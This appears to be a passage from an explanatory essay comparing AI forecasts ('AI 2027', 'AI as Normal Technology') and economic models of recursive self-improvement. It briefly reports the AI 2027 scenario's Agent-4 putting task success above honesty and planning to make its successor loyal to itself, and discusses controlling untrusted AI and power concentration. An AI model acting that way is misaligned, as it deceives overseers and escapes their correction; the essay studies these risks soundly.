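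LeCun's answer also creates a problem, because if the good people need the most powerful AI, somebody has to decide who they are and keep the best systems from everyone else. That would concentrate power, which Bengio had warned against in 2019. A ruler with obedient machines would no longer need soldiers or officials who might refuse an order, so his regime could last much longer than past dictatorships. By Griffiths's definition, a dictatorship that never ended would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

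People could also lose control by handing it to AI themselves. Tegmark argued that companies with AI managers would outcompete those without them, as would armies and governments. Each decision to hand over more authority might be sensible by itself. Mitchell rejected this argument because she did not expect AI to become autonomous enough in the near future, so she disputed the timing more than the mechanism.

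Institutions could be too slow even without misuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that fitting a century of technological progress into ten years would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, because researchers duplicate one another's work and good ideas become harder to find. In what MacAskill and Moorhouse call a conservative scenario, AI increases research effort ten-million-fold, enough in their model for more than three centuries of progress. They concede that experiments and equipment would slow this down. If extra researchers soon had little to do but wait for results, the same increase would give only about a tenfold speed-up, and they admit their case would be less clear. They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

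If change came ten times faster than it does now, a law that took three years to pass would arrive after thirty years' worth of change at today's pace. Legislators could pass simpler laws faster or use AI to help draft them, but voters would still need time to understand what they were agreeing to, and courts to hear the cases.

Ruth, who put the chance of an intelligence explosion ending in catastrophe at 20%, would therefore have to ask what that figure includes. Suppose 12 percentage points come from rogue AI and eight from everything else. If LeCun convinced her that engineers will always keep control of their machines, her estimate would still be 8%. She might even raise that figure, because a machine that obeys more reliably is more useful to someone who wants to seize power.

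## How fast would society change? "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Technology can change society faster than institutions adapt only if it reaches people soon after its invention. Two texts published in April 2025 give conflicting forecasts of how soon AI would do so. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a month-by-month story in which one American company's AI goes from helping programmers to superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its effects to take decades. The essay appeared, by coincidence, twelve days after the scenario, and readers soon treated the two as opposing views.

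### From automated coding to superintelligence

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of "AI 2027", used to work at OpenAI, and his co-author Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster. "AI 2027" follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, which trains each AI system largely to help with AI research and then uses it to build the next.

| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Pace of algorithmic progress |
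|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 solves well-specified coding problems but needs careful management | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 almost matches the best research engineers, but has only modest judgement about what to study | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than any human | 4 times |
| August 2027 | AI systems dominate AI research | 25 times |
| September 2027 | Each copy of Agent-4 does AI research better than any human | 50 times |

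The last column shows how many times faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms than its staff would without AI. A value of three means that it makes three months' worth of improvements in one month. Better algorithms account for only about half of past AI progress, and more computing power accounts for the rest, so Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that improving algorithms four times as fast roughly doubles the overall pace of progress.

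The decisive event of early 2027 is the arrival of the superhuman coder. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario, defines this as a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs enough copies of Agent-3 to match 50,000 top human coders working at 30 times normal speed. That equals the labour of 1.5 million people, but research goes only four times as fast because it also needs good judgement and computing power for experiments.

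The scenario therefore allows for bottlenecks. The jump from a fourfold to a 50-fold speed-up within six months depends on AI acquiring the judgement that Agent-3 lacks. OpenBrain teaches it by giving large teams of copies real research problems and rewarding the most impressive results. This is the weakest step in the scenario, since such feedback comes slowly and there is little data to learn from, as Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge. They describe their estimate of Agent-3's speed-up as an uncertain best guess.

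Agent-4 prioritizes success at tasks over honesty, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the race continues and one that is more hopeful.

Most of this happens out of public view. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 to itself and sells only a smaller version of Agent-3, in July 2027. Even the Pentagon, an early customer, is slow to use OpenBrain's systems because of its bureaucracy. An intelligence explosion of this kind needs only the organisation that built the AI to adopt it quickly.

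Co-author Scott Alexander cautioned readers about the date in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the most likely year for an intelligence explosion, but his median had already moved to 2028, and others on the team expected it later. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was about a one-in-five chance of things moving at least that quickly. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the team had wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely. If a story has five steps and each is 80% likely once the previous ones have happened, the whole story has a 33% chance of coming true.

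### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

"AI as Normal Technology" is an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. It defines invention as developing new AI methods, such as language models, and innovation as turning them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives the example of a language model that becomes a code editor. A few individuals then use the editor to make simple apps, and much later society adapts to software tailored to each person.

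Each stage takes time for a different reason. Developers have to build something useful around a model, and the model's test scores don't show whether they have succeeded. Then people have to learn to use it. In a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Finally, organisations and laws may have to change. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the costs of not replacing it are enormous.

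Some of these barriers are easier to remove than others. When OpenAI released GPT-5, which automatically chooses when to reason at length, use of such reasoning rose dramatically. A better product removed a year-old obstacle in one step, but it can't remove a hospital's liability for malpractice.

The guide also separates deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new ability to hundreds of millions of people on the day it is ready, but its effect depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but this included uses such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

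Heavy use of AI may still achieve little. Narayanan and Kapoor find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not slowing it down, because earlier software had already made the easy savings. In law, AI can simply intensify competition. If both sides in a lawsuit file twice as many documents, the judge has more to read and neither side is closer to winning.

This is a strong argument about the economy, but it does not touch OpenBrain, which needs no customers to improve its AI. Ruling out the scenario also requires Narayanan and Kapoor's further claim that the world outside the laboratory limits how quickly anyone can *build* powerful AI. They think that a system able to do people's jobs would have to learn from doing those jobs, and that no improvement to its design would change this. They offer less evidence for this claim than for slow diffusion. An AI researcher can get plenty of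 feedback inside the laboratory, since code either runs or fails and a training run ends with a score, whereas a system learning to negotiate contracts would have to wait for the other party to respond.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, by the blogger oliviahelens, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labour market of 2035. The version posted on LessWrong objects that a gradual start does not make a technology normal. Electricity also arrived gradually, but it never began improving itself.

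### Preparing for harm or restricting access

Slow diffusion offers no protection against criminals, who can use AI to attack a company without first having to reorganise one. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They are replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of jobs but thinks the dangers may justify extraordinary regulation. Their argument about misuse rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how well society prepares.

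Their preferred policy is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises four kinds of measure: protecting democratic institutions, building the technical and political skills needed for defence, taking steps that help however AI develops, and taking steps that assume people remain in control of it. Resilience to biological weapons would include screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Resilience to cyberattacks would mean paying experts to find weaknesses in the computer systems of schools, hospitals and power grids before attackers do.

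The main alternative is nonproliferation, or preventing most people from obtaining dangerous AI. Governments can restrict nuclear weapons because these require enriched uranium, which is very hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best. Governments would have to license new models and restrict what researchers may publish, and one cheaper training method could still make these controls ineffective. By then, a society that had relied on them would have neglected its other defences.

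Narayanan and Kapoor support this with the history of hacking tools. For years, programs that automatically search software for weaknesses have been better at finding them than unaided people. These programs were freely available, and defenders benefited because they had deeper access to their own systems. But the transition was painful, and teenagers brought down leading websites. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that the American government is bad at the patient co-ordination that resilience needs.

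The precedent does not apply to every danger. Software companies could fix their products after an attack and send the fix to everyone, but a vaccine takes far longer to distribute. Better-protected hospitals would also do little against Agent-4. For a system like that, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on controlling AI whose goals people cannot trust, which they say "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Kokotajlo and Lifland expect such controls to fail once the systems are much more capable than their overseers.

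### One text by both sides

Alexander wrote a long response to Narayanan and Kapoor, who answered a few of its points in their guide but declined to go through the rest. They thought he had misunderstood their argument. Alexander asked why they barely mentioned recursive self-improvement, which is central to his own view. They had said little about it because they think limits outside the machine matter more. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred moderated conversations to exchanging essays, because each side can ask the other what it means, and had taken part in eight to ten within a year.

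In July 2025, members of both groups attended a two-day workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. To their surprise, they could not find a strongly held disagreement about the near future. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, then drafted a joint statement from his conversations with both groups, and they rewrote it until each was satisfied that it represented their views. Asterisk published the statement as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* on 12 November 2025.

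Much of the agreement depends on how "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) is defined. The signatories use the term for systems that learn, adapt, work independently and co-operate at least as well as top humans, and that can do nearly everything people can, but faster and more cheaply. Both groups agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived within ten years, and that AI will be one until strong AGI is close. Until then, automating one part of research mostly shifts the delay to another part, and industries hand over tasks gradually.

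They also agree that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo only barely agrees, since his median forecast was 2030. Thomas Larsen, another co-author of the scenario, gave 2033, and Lifland gave 2035. All three had given earlier dates in April, and they have revised their forecasts again since. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

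Both groups want independent audits, whistleblower protection and more expertise in government. They agree that alignment is unsolved, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep it away from critical decisions. They also agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one, although Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect one.

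The two essays of April 2025 could easily have given readers the mistaken impression that their authors disagreed about 2027. The joint text corrects this by giving the "AI 2027" team's actual median forecasts beside the date in their story. It also states each remaining disagreement directly after the agreement it qualifies, so readers don't have to work out how the two relate, as they would with two essays printed side by side. For example, both groups think AI could soon beat experts on most existing benchmarks, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to reveal little about real jobs, while the "AI 2027" team treats some benchmarks of AI research as important evidence.

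The drawback of this method is vagueness. The signatories say it is *possible* that AI will master the benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but also that none of them would be *that surprised* if it still could not reliably book a flight by the end of 2029. Almost any outcome would be consistent with both statements. The signatories promised to develop measurements that would distinguish the two futures, which would be more useful than further agreement.

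Each side has named some evidence elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement succeeds. According to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said in an interview that he would change his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Kokotajlo's group tracks how much AI speeds up research, how much AI companies earn and the length of the coding tasks AI can complete.

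### The forecasts and the benchmarks

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, found that the quantities forecast in the scenario were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the progress expected by January 2027, 21 months after the scenario's publication, would take 32 months and arrive in December 2027. Superintelligence would slip from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group also expected growth in computing power to slow, which would put the transition from automated coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

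Publishing such a scorecard is unusual and admirable, but the test is lenient. The authors graded themselves, and the average depends on how they weight the categories. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75%, because nearly half of them concern computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor could also have made many of the descriptive predictions for 2025, such as that impressive agents would bungle simple errands.

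The scenario's most important prediction, how much AI would speed up AI research, was also its least accurate. A commenter on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the speedup had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted for that date. AI Futures Project explained that its starting estimate had been too high. It had published the scenario before METR ran a trial in which experienced programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them. By the end of 2025, AI was helping about as much as the group had believed it was helping at the start of the year.

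In the scenario, this speed-up reaches 1.9 times by the end of 2026, when the leading company has annual revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. AI Futures Project found that OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in October, a level that companies in the scenario reached in June.

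Benchmark results were mixed. AI Futures Project had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, but the best model scored 74.5%. Forecasters in a survey were also too optimistic, predicting 88% by the end of the year, when the best score was 81%. But the length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time, as measured by METR, grew about as fast as AI Futures Project's model required for a superhuman coder in March 2027. This was only 66% of the pace of the curve that the group had originally published, which contained an error.

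Faster progress would not have shown which group was right, because both expect AI to master benchmarks soon but disagree about what that would mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* observes that someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of human-level AI can expect it to take a long time without expecting slow progress on benchmarks.

### Writing more code and releasing more software

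Evidence about adoption is harder to interpret. Enthusiasts often cite a chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that two months is too short for people to reorganise their work, and that a year later the number had apparently only doubled. The commenter on Second Thoughts wrote that stories about businesses struggling to use AI should carry much less weight than the AI companies' rapidly growing revenue. Revenue shows that customers are paying for AI, but it doesn't measure how much more they produce with it.

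When Narayanan and Kapoor answered Thompson, he had already accepted their view of jobs because American economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. *AI 2027* describes turmoil among junior programmers in late 2026, but it would hardly show in national averages. The ordinary spread of AI could cause the same turmoil if employers stopped hiring beginners before they dismissed anyone.

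Software is the clearest place to compare what AI produces with what people get from it. When Anthropic surveyed its technical staff, the median respondent reported that AI doubled their coding productivity. AI Futures Project infers that AI research as a whole sped up by much less, because it also depends on computing power. Even the doubling is uncertain because, as a reader of the group's blog noted, METR's trial had shown that such self-reports are poor evidence.

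Suppose a team needs 100 hours to release a new version of its program: 40 to write code and 60 to decide what to build, test it and get it approved. If AI makes the coding twice as fast, the release takes 80 hours, and the team can release 25% more versions in the same time. This invented example shows how the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes can turn a large gain in coding into a small gain in finished software. The team's customers would also have no more time to try new programs.

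Both groups can explain this. To Narayanan and Kapoor, it shows the gap between what AI can do and the effect it has. Kokotajlo's group built the same pattern into the scenario, where 1.5 million coders' worth of labour makes research only four times as fast. They disagree about the 60 hours. Most of those hours could also disappear if AI learns to choose what to build and to test it reliably, but they will remain, however capable AI becomes, if they are mostly spent waiting for customers, regulators and experiments.

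### What would tell the two views apart

Slow adoption so far is weak evidence against *AI 2027*, because *AI 2027* also predicts slow adoption before strong AGI. Rapid progress on benchmarks is equally weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. They warned readers against joining their side because GPT-5 was disappointing, or leaving it because of a breakthrough. This is consistent, but it also means that most news about AI cannot count against their view. They describe the core of their thesis as almost tautological, and a claim that is nearly true by definition cannot predict much.

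Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are easier to test. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They argue that vast amounts of computation give a machine a decisive advantage in chess but not in forecasting, where expert teams with simple tools can already extract nearly all the useful information from the data. Alexander objected that humans are unlikely to be near the limit of forecasting ability because evolution never selected them for it. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends on tools, including AI, rather than biology. A contest could settle this only if both sides agreed beforehand which tools the human team may use, since a team that can consult the AI will rarely do much worse than the AI.

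Measuring how much training successive models need for an unfamiliar job would help here, as it would in Hanson and Yudkowsky's dispute. Employers could also start recording now how long they keep checking an AI system's work. Kokotajlo's group should expect that period to shrink quickly as the systems approach strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor should expect it to stay long, because organisations and liability rules change slowly. These records would be evidence about the speed of social change whether or not an intelligence explosion ever happens.

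But if the scenario is right, figures from ordinary firms would give little warning. Outsiders would be using older and weaker systems, so statistics on jobs and adoption might look unremarkable until OpenBrain's research was already running at many times its former pace. The most important evidence about an intelligence explosion is how much AI companies' own research speeds up as AI does more of it, and the public learns that only if the companies measure it honestly and publish the results.

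## Can AI research speed itself up without limit? Naam and the growth models of 2026

Once AI does AI research, better AI adds to the research effort, but each advance leaves fewer easy ideas to find. In 2026 several economists and a science fiction writer tried to work out which effect is stronger. Most of them considered a demanding case, in which software must speed up its own improvement while the number of computer chips stays the same.

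### The growth equation

Let *A* be the quality of AI software, meaning the amount of research that a fixed stock of chips can do when running it. Suppose AI does all the research. Effort then grows in proportion to *A*, since software that is twice as good does twice as much work on the same chips. Economists commonly assume that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to effort to the power λ, multiplied by *A* to the power −β. Putting *A* in place of effort gives:

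growth rate of *A* = a constant × *A* to the power (λ − β)

λ (lambda) measures the returns to effort. If λ is 0.6, twice the effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts the progress from a given effort by about 29%. With both values, progress becomes about 7% faster after every doubling of *A*.

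Progress accelerates if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that *r* is 1 if doubling the research input doubles the efficiency of the software, and 2 if it quadruples the efficiency.

Suppose the first doubling of *A* takes six months and λ is 0.6. The table shows what follows from three values of β.

| β | *r* | Tenth doubling takes | First ten doublings take | First twenty take |
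|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 3 months | 45 months | 67 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months | 120 months |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 15 months | 100 months | 383 months |

In the top row, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 90 months, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion. But the rows differ much less at first than later. Ten doublings make software 1,024 times as good, and even when *r* is 0.8, they take little more than eight years with no new chips. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) similarly doubts that the debate has much practical importance, because he expects steady progress to make AI superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years anyway.

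The condition can also be expressed as the factor by which research effort must grow with each doubling of *A* to keep progress at a constant pace. This factor is 1.78 in the top row, 2 in the middle and 2.38 at the bottom. Since each doubling of *A* also doubles the available effort, AI can speed up its own progress only if the factor is below 2. The factor was only about 1.14 in Thorstad's example of transistors, but transistors could not do the research.

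### Estimates of *r*

Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Tom Davidson published two estimates in 2025 reports for Forethought, both assuming that AI has fully automated AI research. He and Daniel Eth put *r* between 1 and 4, while he and Thomas Houlden gave a central estimate of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares these with his own estimate and with others by Ho and Whitfill and by Ege Erdil and colleagues. The times in the table below come from the growth equation, again with a first doubling of six months and λ at 0.6.

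| Estimate | Evidence | Central *r* | Ten doublings take | Range of *r* | Ten doublings across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 7.6 years | 0.53–1.12 | 4 to 44 years |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 4.4 years | 0.45–2.52 | 2 to 121 years |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 3.7 years | 0.4–3.6 | 2 to 295 years |
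| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 3.5 years | 0.73–2.09 | 2 to 11 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 2.4 years | 1.07–3.21 | 2 to 4 years |

Most of the central estimates are a little above 1, which gives mild support to people who expect an explosion. But only one of the five ranges lies entirely above 1. Davidson and Houlden's range allows for a thousandfold improvement in two years or in three centuries.

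### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

The futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam thinks the self-improvement loop is much weaker than this. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post on Smith's blog in September 2026, he estimated that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects AI to improve itself without human help at some point, but doubts that this will lead to runaway superintelligence unless someone makes a major conceptual breakthrough.

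Naam relies heavily on OpenAI's records of how its models perform in real research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. They could do tasks of about 15 minutes with 80% reliability, and this length was about the same in July as over the first seven months of the year. Benchmarks suggest the models can handle much longer tasks. Naam uses Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a five-point gain on its capability index, the ECI, roughly doubles the length of task METR measures. By that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol should manage four-hour tasks with 80% reliability, 16 times the length in OpenAI's records. "AI 2027" forecast about 11 hours for July 2026, or 44 times that length. Anthropic's figures also show limited autonomy, as its AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none autonomously.

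A 16-fold gap is only four doublings. The length of task in METR's tests has doubled every 131 days since 2023, so if AI's performance in real research improved at that rate, it would be about 17 months behind the benchmarks. Naam's better evidence is that OpenAI's figure did not grow, but this is uncertain too, because the figure covers only seven months and staff may give better models harder tasks that take a person just as long.

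Smith summarises the rest of Naam's case. Research has diminishing returns, so each increase in AI's ability should speed up research by less than the last. Faster progress would also take exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating, but METR reported an acceleration at Anthropic two months later.

In the growth equation, a loop that must become five times stronger has an *r* of 0.2. If the first doubling took six months and λ were 0.6, the second would take 32 months and the third about 14 years. Progress would almost stop unless companies kept adding chips and people. None of the ranges in the table goes that low, but they describe research that AI does entirely by itself, so part of the difference may come from how much help AI still needs. If so, the loop will strengthen as AI needs less help, and Naam's figure, which describes 2026,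 could soon be out of date.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely. According to Smith, they find that AI progress has accelerated but each unit costs more than the last. Their economic model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This is evidence that β is greater than zero, but that is true in every row of the worked example, including the one that ends in an explosion. Even in that row, the effort needed rises by 78% with each doubling. Rising costs count against an explosion only if they rise faster than better AI can offset them.

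### A threshold of 15%

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop can already sustain itself. They multiply three numbers, and progress accelerates by itself if the result is greater than 1:

- the return to research, which is *r* again and which they set at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled every year;
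- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point of AI capability on the ECI;
- the effect of better algorithms on capability, which they put at 6.5 on the same index.

They have almost no direct evidence for the middle number, so they calculate how large it would have to be. Since 1/6.5 is about 0.15, each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

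Anthropic's experience is a rough comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster, but Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is a gain of 9% a point. At 15% a point, they would be about nine times as productive.

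Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It also covers engineers' work, which is only one input to research, so the real average is probably below 9%. But an average since early 2025 obscures any recent increase, and a self-sustaining acceleration requires only that the latest models pass the threshold.

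Changing one input can reverse the conclusion. The assumption that efficiency triples every year comes from a 2024 study, but a more recent estimate in their list of evidence is tenfold. That would make *r* about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% a point, and Anthropic's reported gain would exceed it. Faster growth in research inputs, which may already be happening, would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

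Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the middle number from company budgets. Older data imply that one more point on the index is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of an AI researcher. If companies spend their money efficiently, the extra copies add to research effort in proportion to their share of the research budget. For one point to add 15% to research effort, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers if a point is worth 30% more copies, and all of it if a point is worth 15% more. No company has published this share.

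### Why Tadepalli needs two conditions

An equation with a single measure of software quality implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible and doubts that any number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

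Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power does on research tasks that AI can perform. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks ever faster, but the research is still held up until people do the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. So efficiency and capability each have their own version of *r*, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion to occur.

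For efficiency, he estimates that AI does about 2.5 times as much work per unit of computing power each year, while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of these growth rates is 1.07 on a logarithmic scale. For capability, he combines METR's measurements of how quickly AI has progressed to longer tasks with the time people needed for 96 of METR's test tasks. He calculates that AI takes over about 60% of the work people still do each time the length of task it can manage doubles. After removing the progress that came from more computing power, he gets a capability figure of 3.45.

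Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range of plausible values. An explosion occurred in the 49% of them where both figures exceeded 1. In another 37% only capability improved fast enough, and in 7% only efficiency did. Efficiency is therefore the likelier obstacle, though his central estimate for it is only slightly above 1. Lowering that estimate by about 6% would prevent the explosion, and raising it by the same amount would make the margin look comfortable.

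Tadepalli says that 49% is the share of cases in which his assumptions produce an explosion, not the probability of one, and that it depends on the ranges he chose. It therefore doesn't confirm Ruth's estimate of a 50% chance of an explosion once AI takes over AI research. His model also always leaves some tasks to people, so it doesn't describe the situation she had in mind. Kokotajlo's group expects AI that is better than any human at choosing what to study to be a main cause of an explosion, but Tadepalli's model treats such AI only as a gain in efficiency.

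Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while learning everything else would remove only 24%. Tadepalli averages four estimates of this rate. Three are between 2.5-fold and 3.2-fold growth a year, and the fourth is 9% a year. Without the fourth, his efficiency figure would be about 1.26. If only the fourth were right, the figure would be about 0.1, and the loop would be as weak as Naam says.

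Naam's evidence also casts doubt on the capability figure. Tadepalli assumes that real research tasks yield to AI at the same rate as METR's test tasks, and his estimate of how work is distributed depends on just 15 tasks longer than four hours. If AI remained limited to 15-minute tasks in real research, as OpenAI's records suggest it was in early 2026, capability would be the obstacle, however cheap AI became to run.

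### Patel's case for a rapid takeoff

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI will soon master AI research for the same reason it mastered mathematics. In a passage Smith quotes, Patel says that in 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and that three years later one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. He thinks AI goes from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years wherever it can check its answers and practise thousands of times. He thinks AI research meets both conditions and also rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from different fields.

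Patel estimates that an automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work per week as a human one, because today's AI already works at about ten times human speed and needs no nights or weekends off. The arithmetic is about right, since a week has 168 hours and a person works about 40 of them. He also expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more practice environments than exist today, which could relieve a shortage of training data.

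With λ at 0.6, fifty times as much work would make progress only about ten times as fast. That would still cut the first doubling in the worked example from six months to 18 days, and ten doublings would take ten months even with *r* at 0.8. Patel's argument can therefore succeed without an *r* above 1. Software would become a thousand times better in less than a year, and then progress would slow down.

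Naam agrees that AI becomes superhuman in subjects where a machine can generate its own practice problems and check the answers almost perfectly. He and Patel disagree about how much of AI research is like that. A program can measure within minutes whether new code runs faster on a chip, but testing whether a new design works in a very large model may take a very large experiment. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. Some of these improvements have low limits. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can get at most twice as fast on that chip. Progress could then come in a spurt that ends when the easily checked improvements run out.

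### Chips and experiments

Patel's researchers would think faster than people, but their experiments would run on the same chips as before. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models. Whether this limit would slow an intelligence explosion depends on how well extra thinking can substitute for extra experiments.

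*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, gives opposite answers from the same kind of data. Labour and computing power substitute for each other easily when Whitfill and Wu count all research computing, so a much larger AI workforce could make good use of the same chips. But when they count only experiments close to the size of the largest models, the two hardly substitute at all, so ten times as many researchers would achieve little without ten times as much computing power. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their data on wages and research computing were limited.

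Better researchers could reduce the problem. Chan and colleagues suggest that such researchers might predict large models' behaviour more accurately from small experiments, make experiments cheaper, or find improvements that need no experiments. But if past progress depended on larger and larger computers, these remedies might not be enough.

This is why Tadepalli's fourth estimate is so low. It draws on experiments that involved retraining older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. The experiments accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of model size. The transformer, for example, helps large models much more than small ones. If most improvements work like this, better algorithms will achieve little once companies stop adding computing power.

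Historical data may overstate this limit, however. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have developed methods suited to large computers because they expected computers to keep growing. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit those chips. We can't tell how well that search would have gone from a period in which algorithms and computing power grew together.

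Time may also impose a limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by Forethought, shows that growth can't reach infinity on a finite date unless the time each round of self-improvement takes falls rapidly towards zero. In the worked example with *r* at 1.2, the eleventh doubling takes three months. If every doubling required a new model that took three months to train, the acceleration would end there. Progress would still be fast, with software becoming 16 times as good every year. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, published by Epoch AI, adds that a growing research workforce helps only if all of it can work at once.

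In practice, the number of chips is not fixed. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more computing power and data, and Cunningham and colleagues show that this can sustain acceleration even if better software alone cannot. But this economic loop is slower, and funding could run short if research costs grow faster than the economy. Local opposition also led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

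### The missing data

Much of the information that would settle these questions is inside AI companies. Since 2024, outsiders have had only uncertain estimates of the computing power used to train new models, so they can't easily tell how much of the improvement comes from better algorithms and how much from more computing power. They know roughly how many people the companies employ but not how many do research. Tadepalli's best estimate of efficiency comes from the prices of a small set of freely downloadable models between April 2024 and November 2025, but his figure for staff growth begins in late 2022.

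Another problem is that most of the available estimates track how much computing power it takes to train a model of a given quality. Once a model exists, the size of the AI workforce depends on how much computing power it takes to run. Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows whether research effort reduces both requirements at similar rates.

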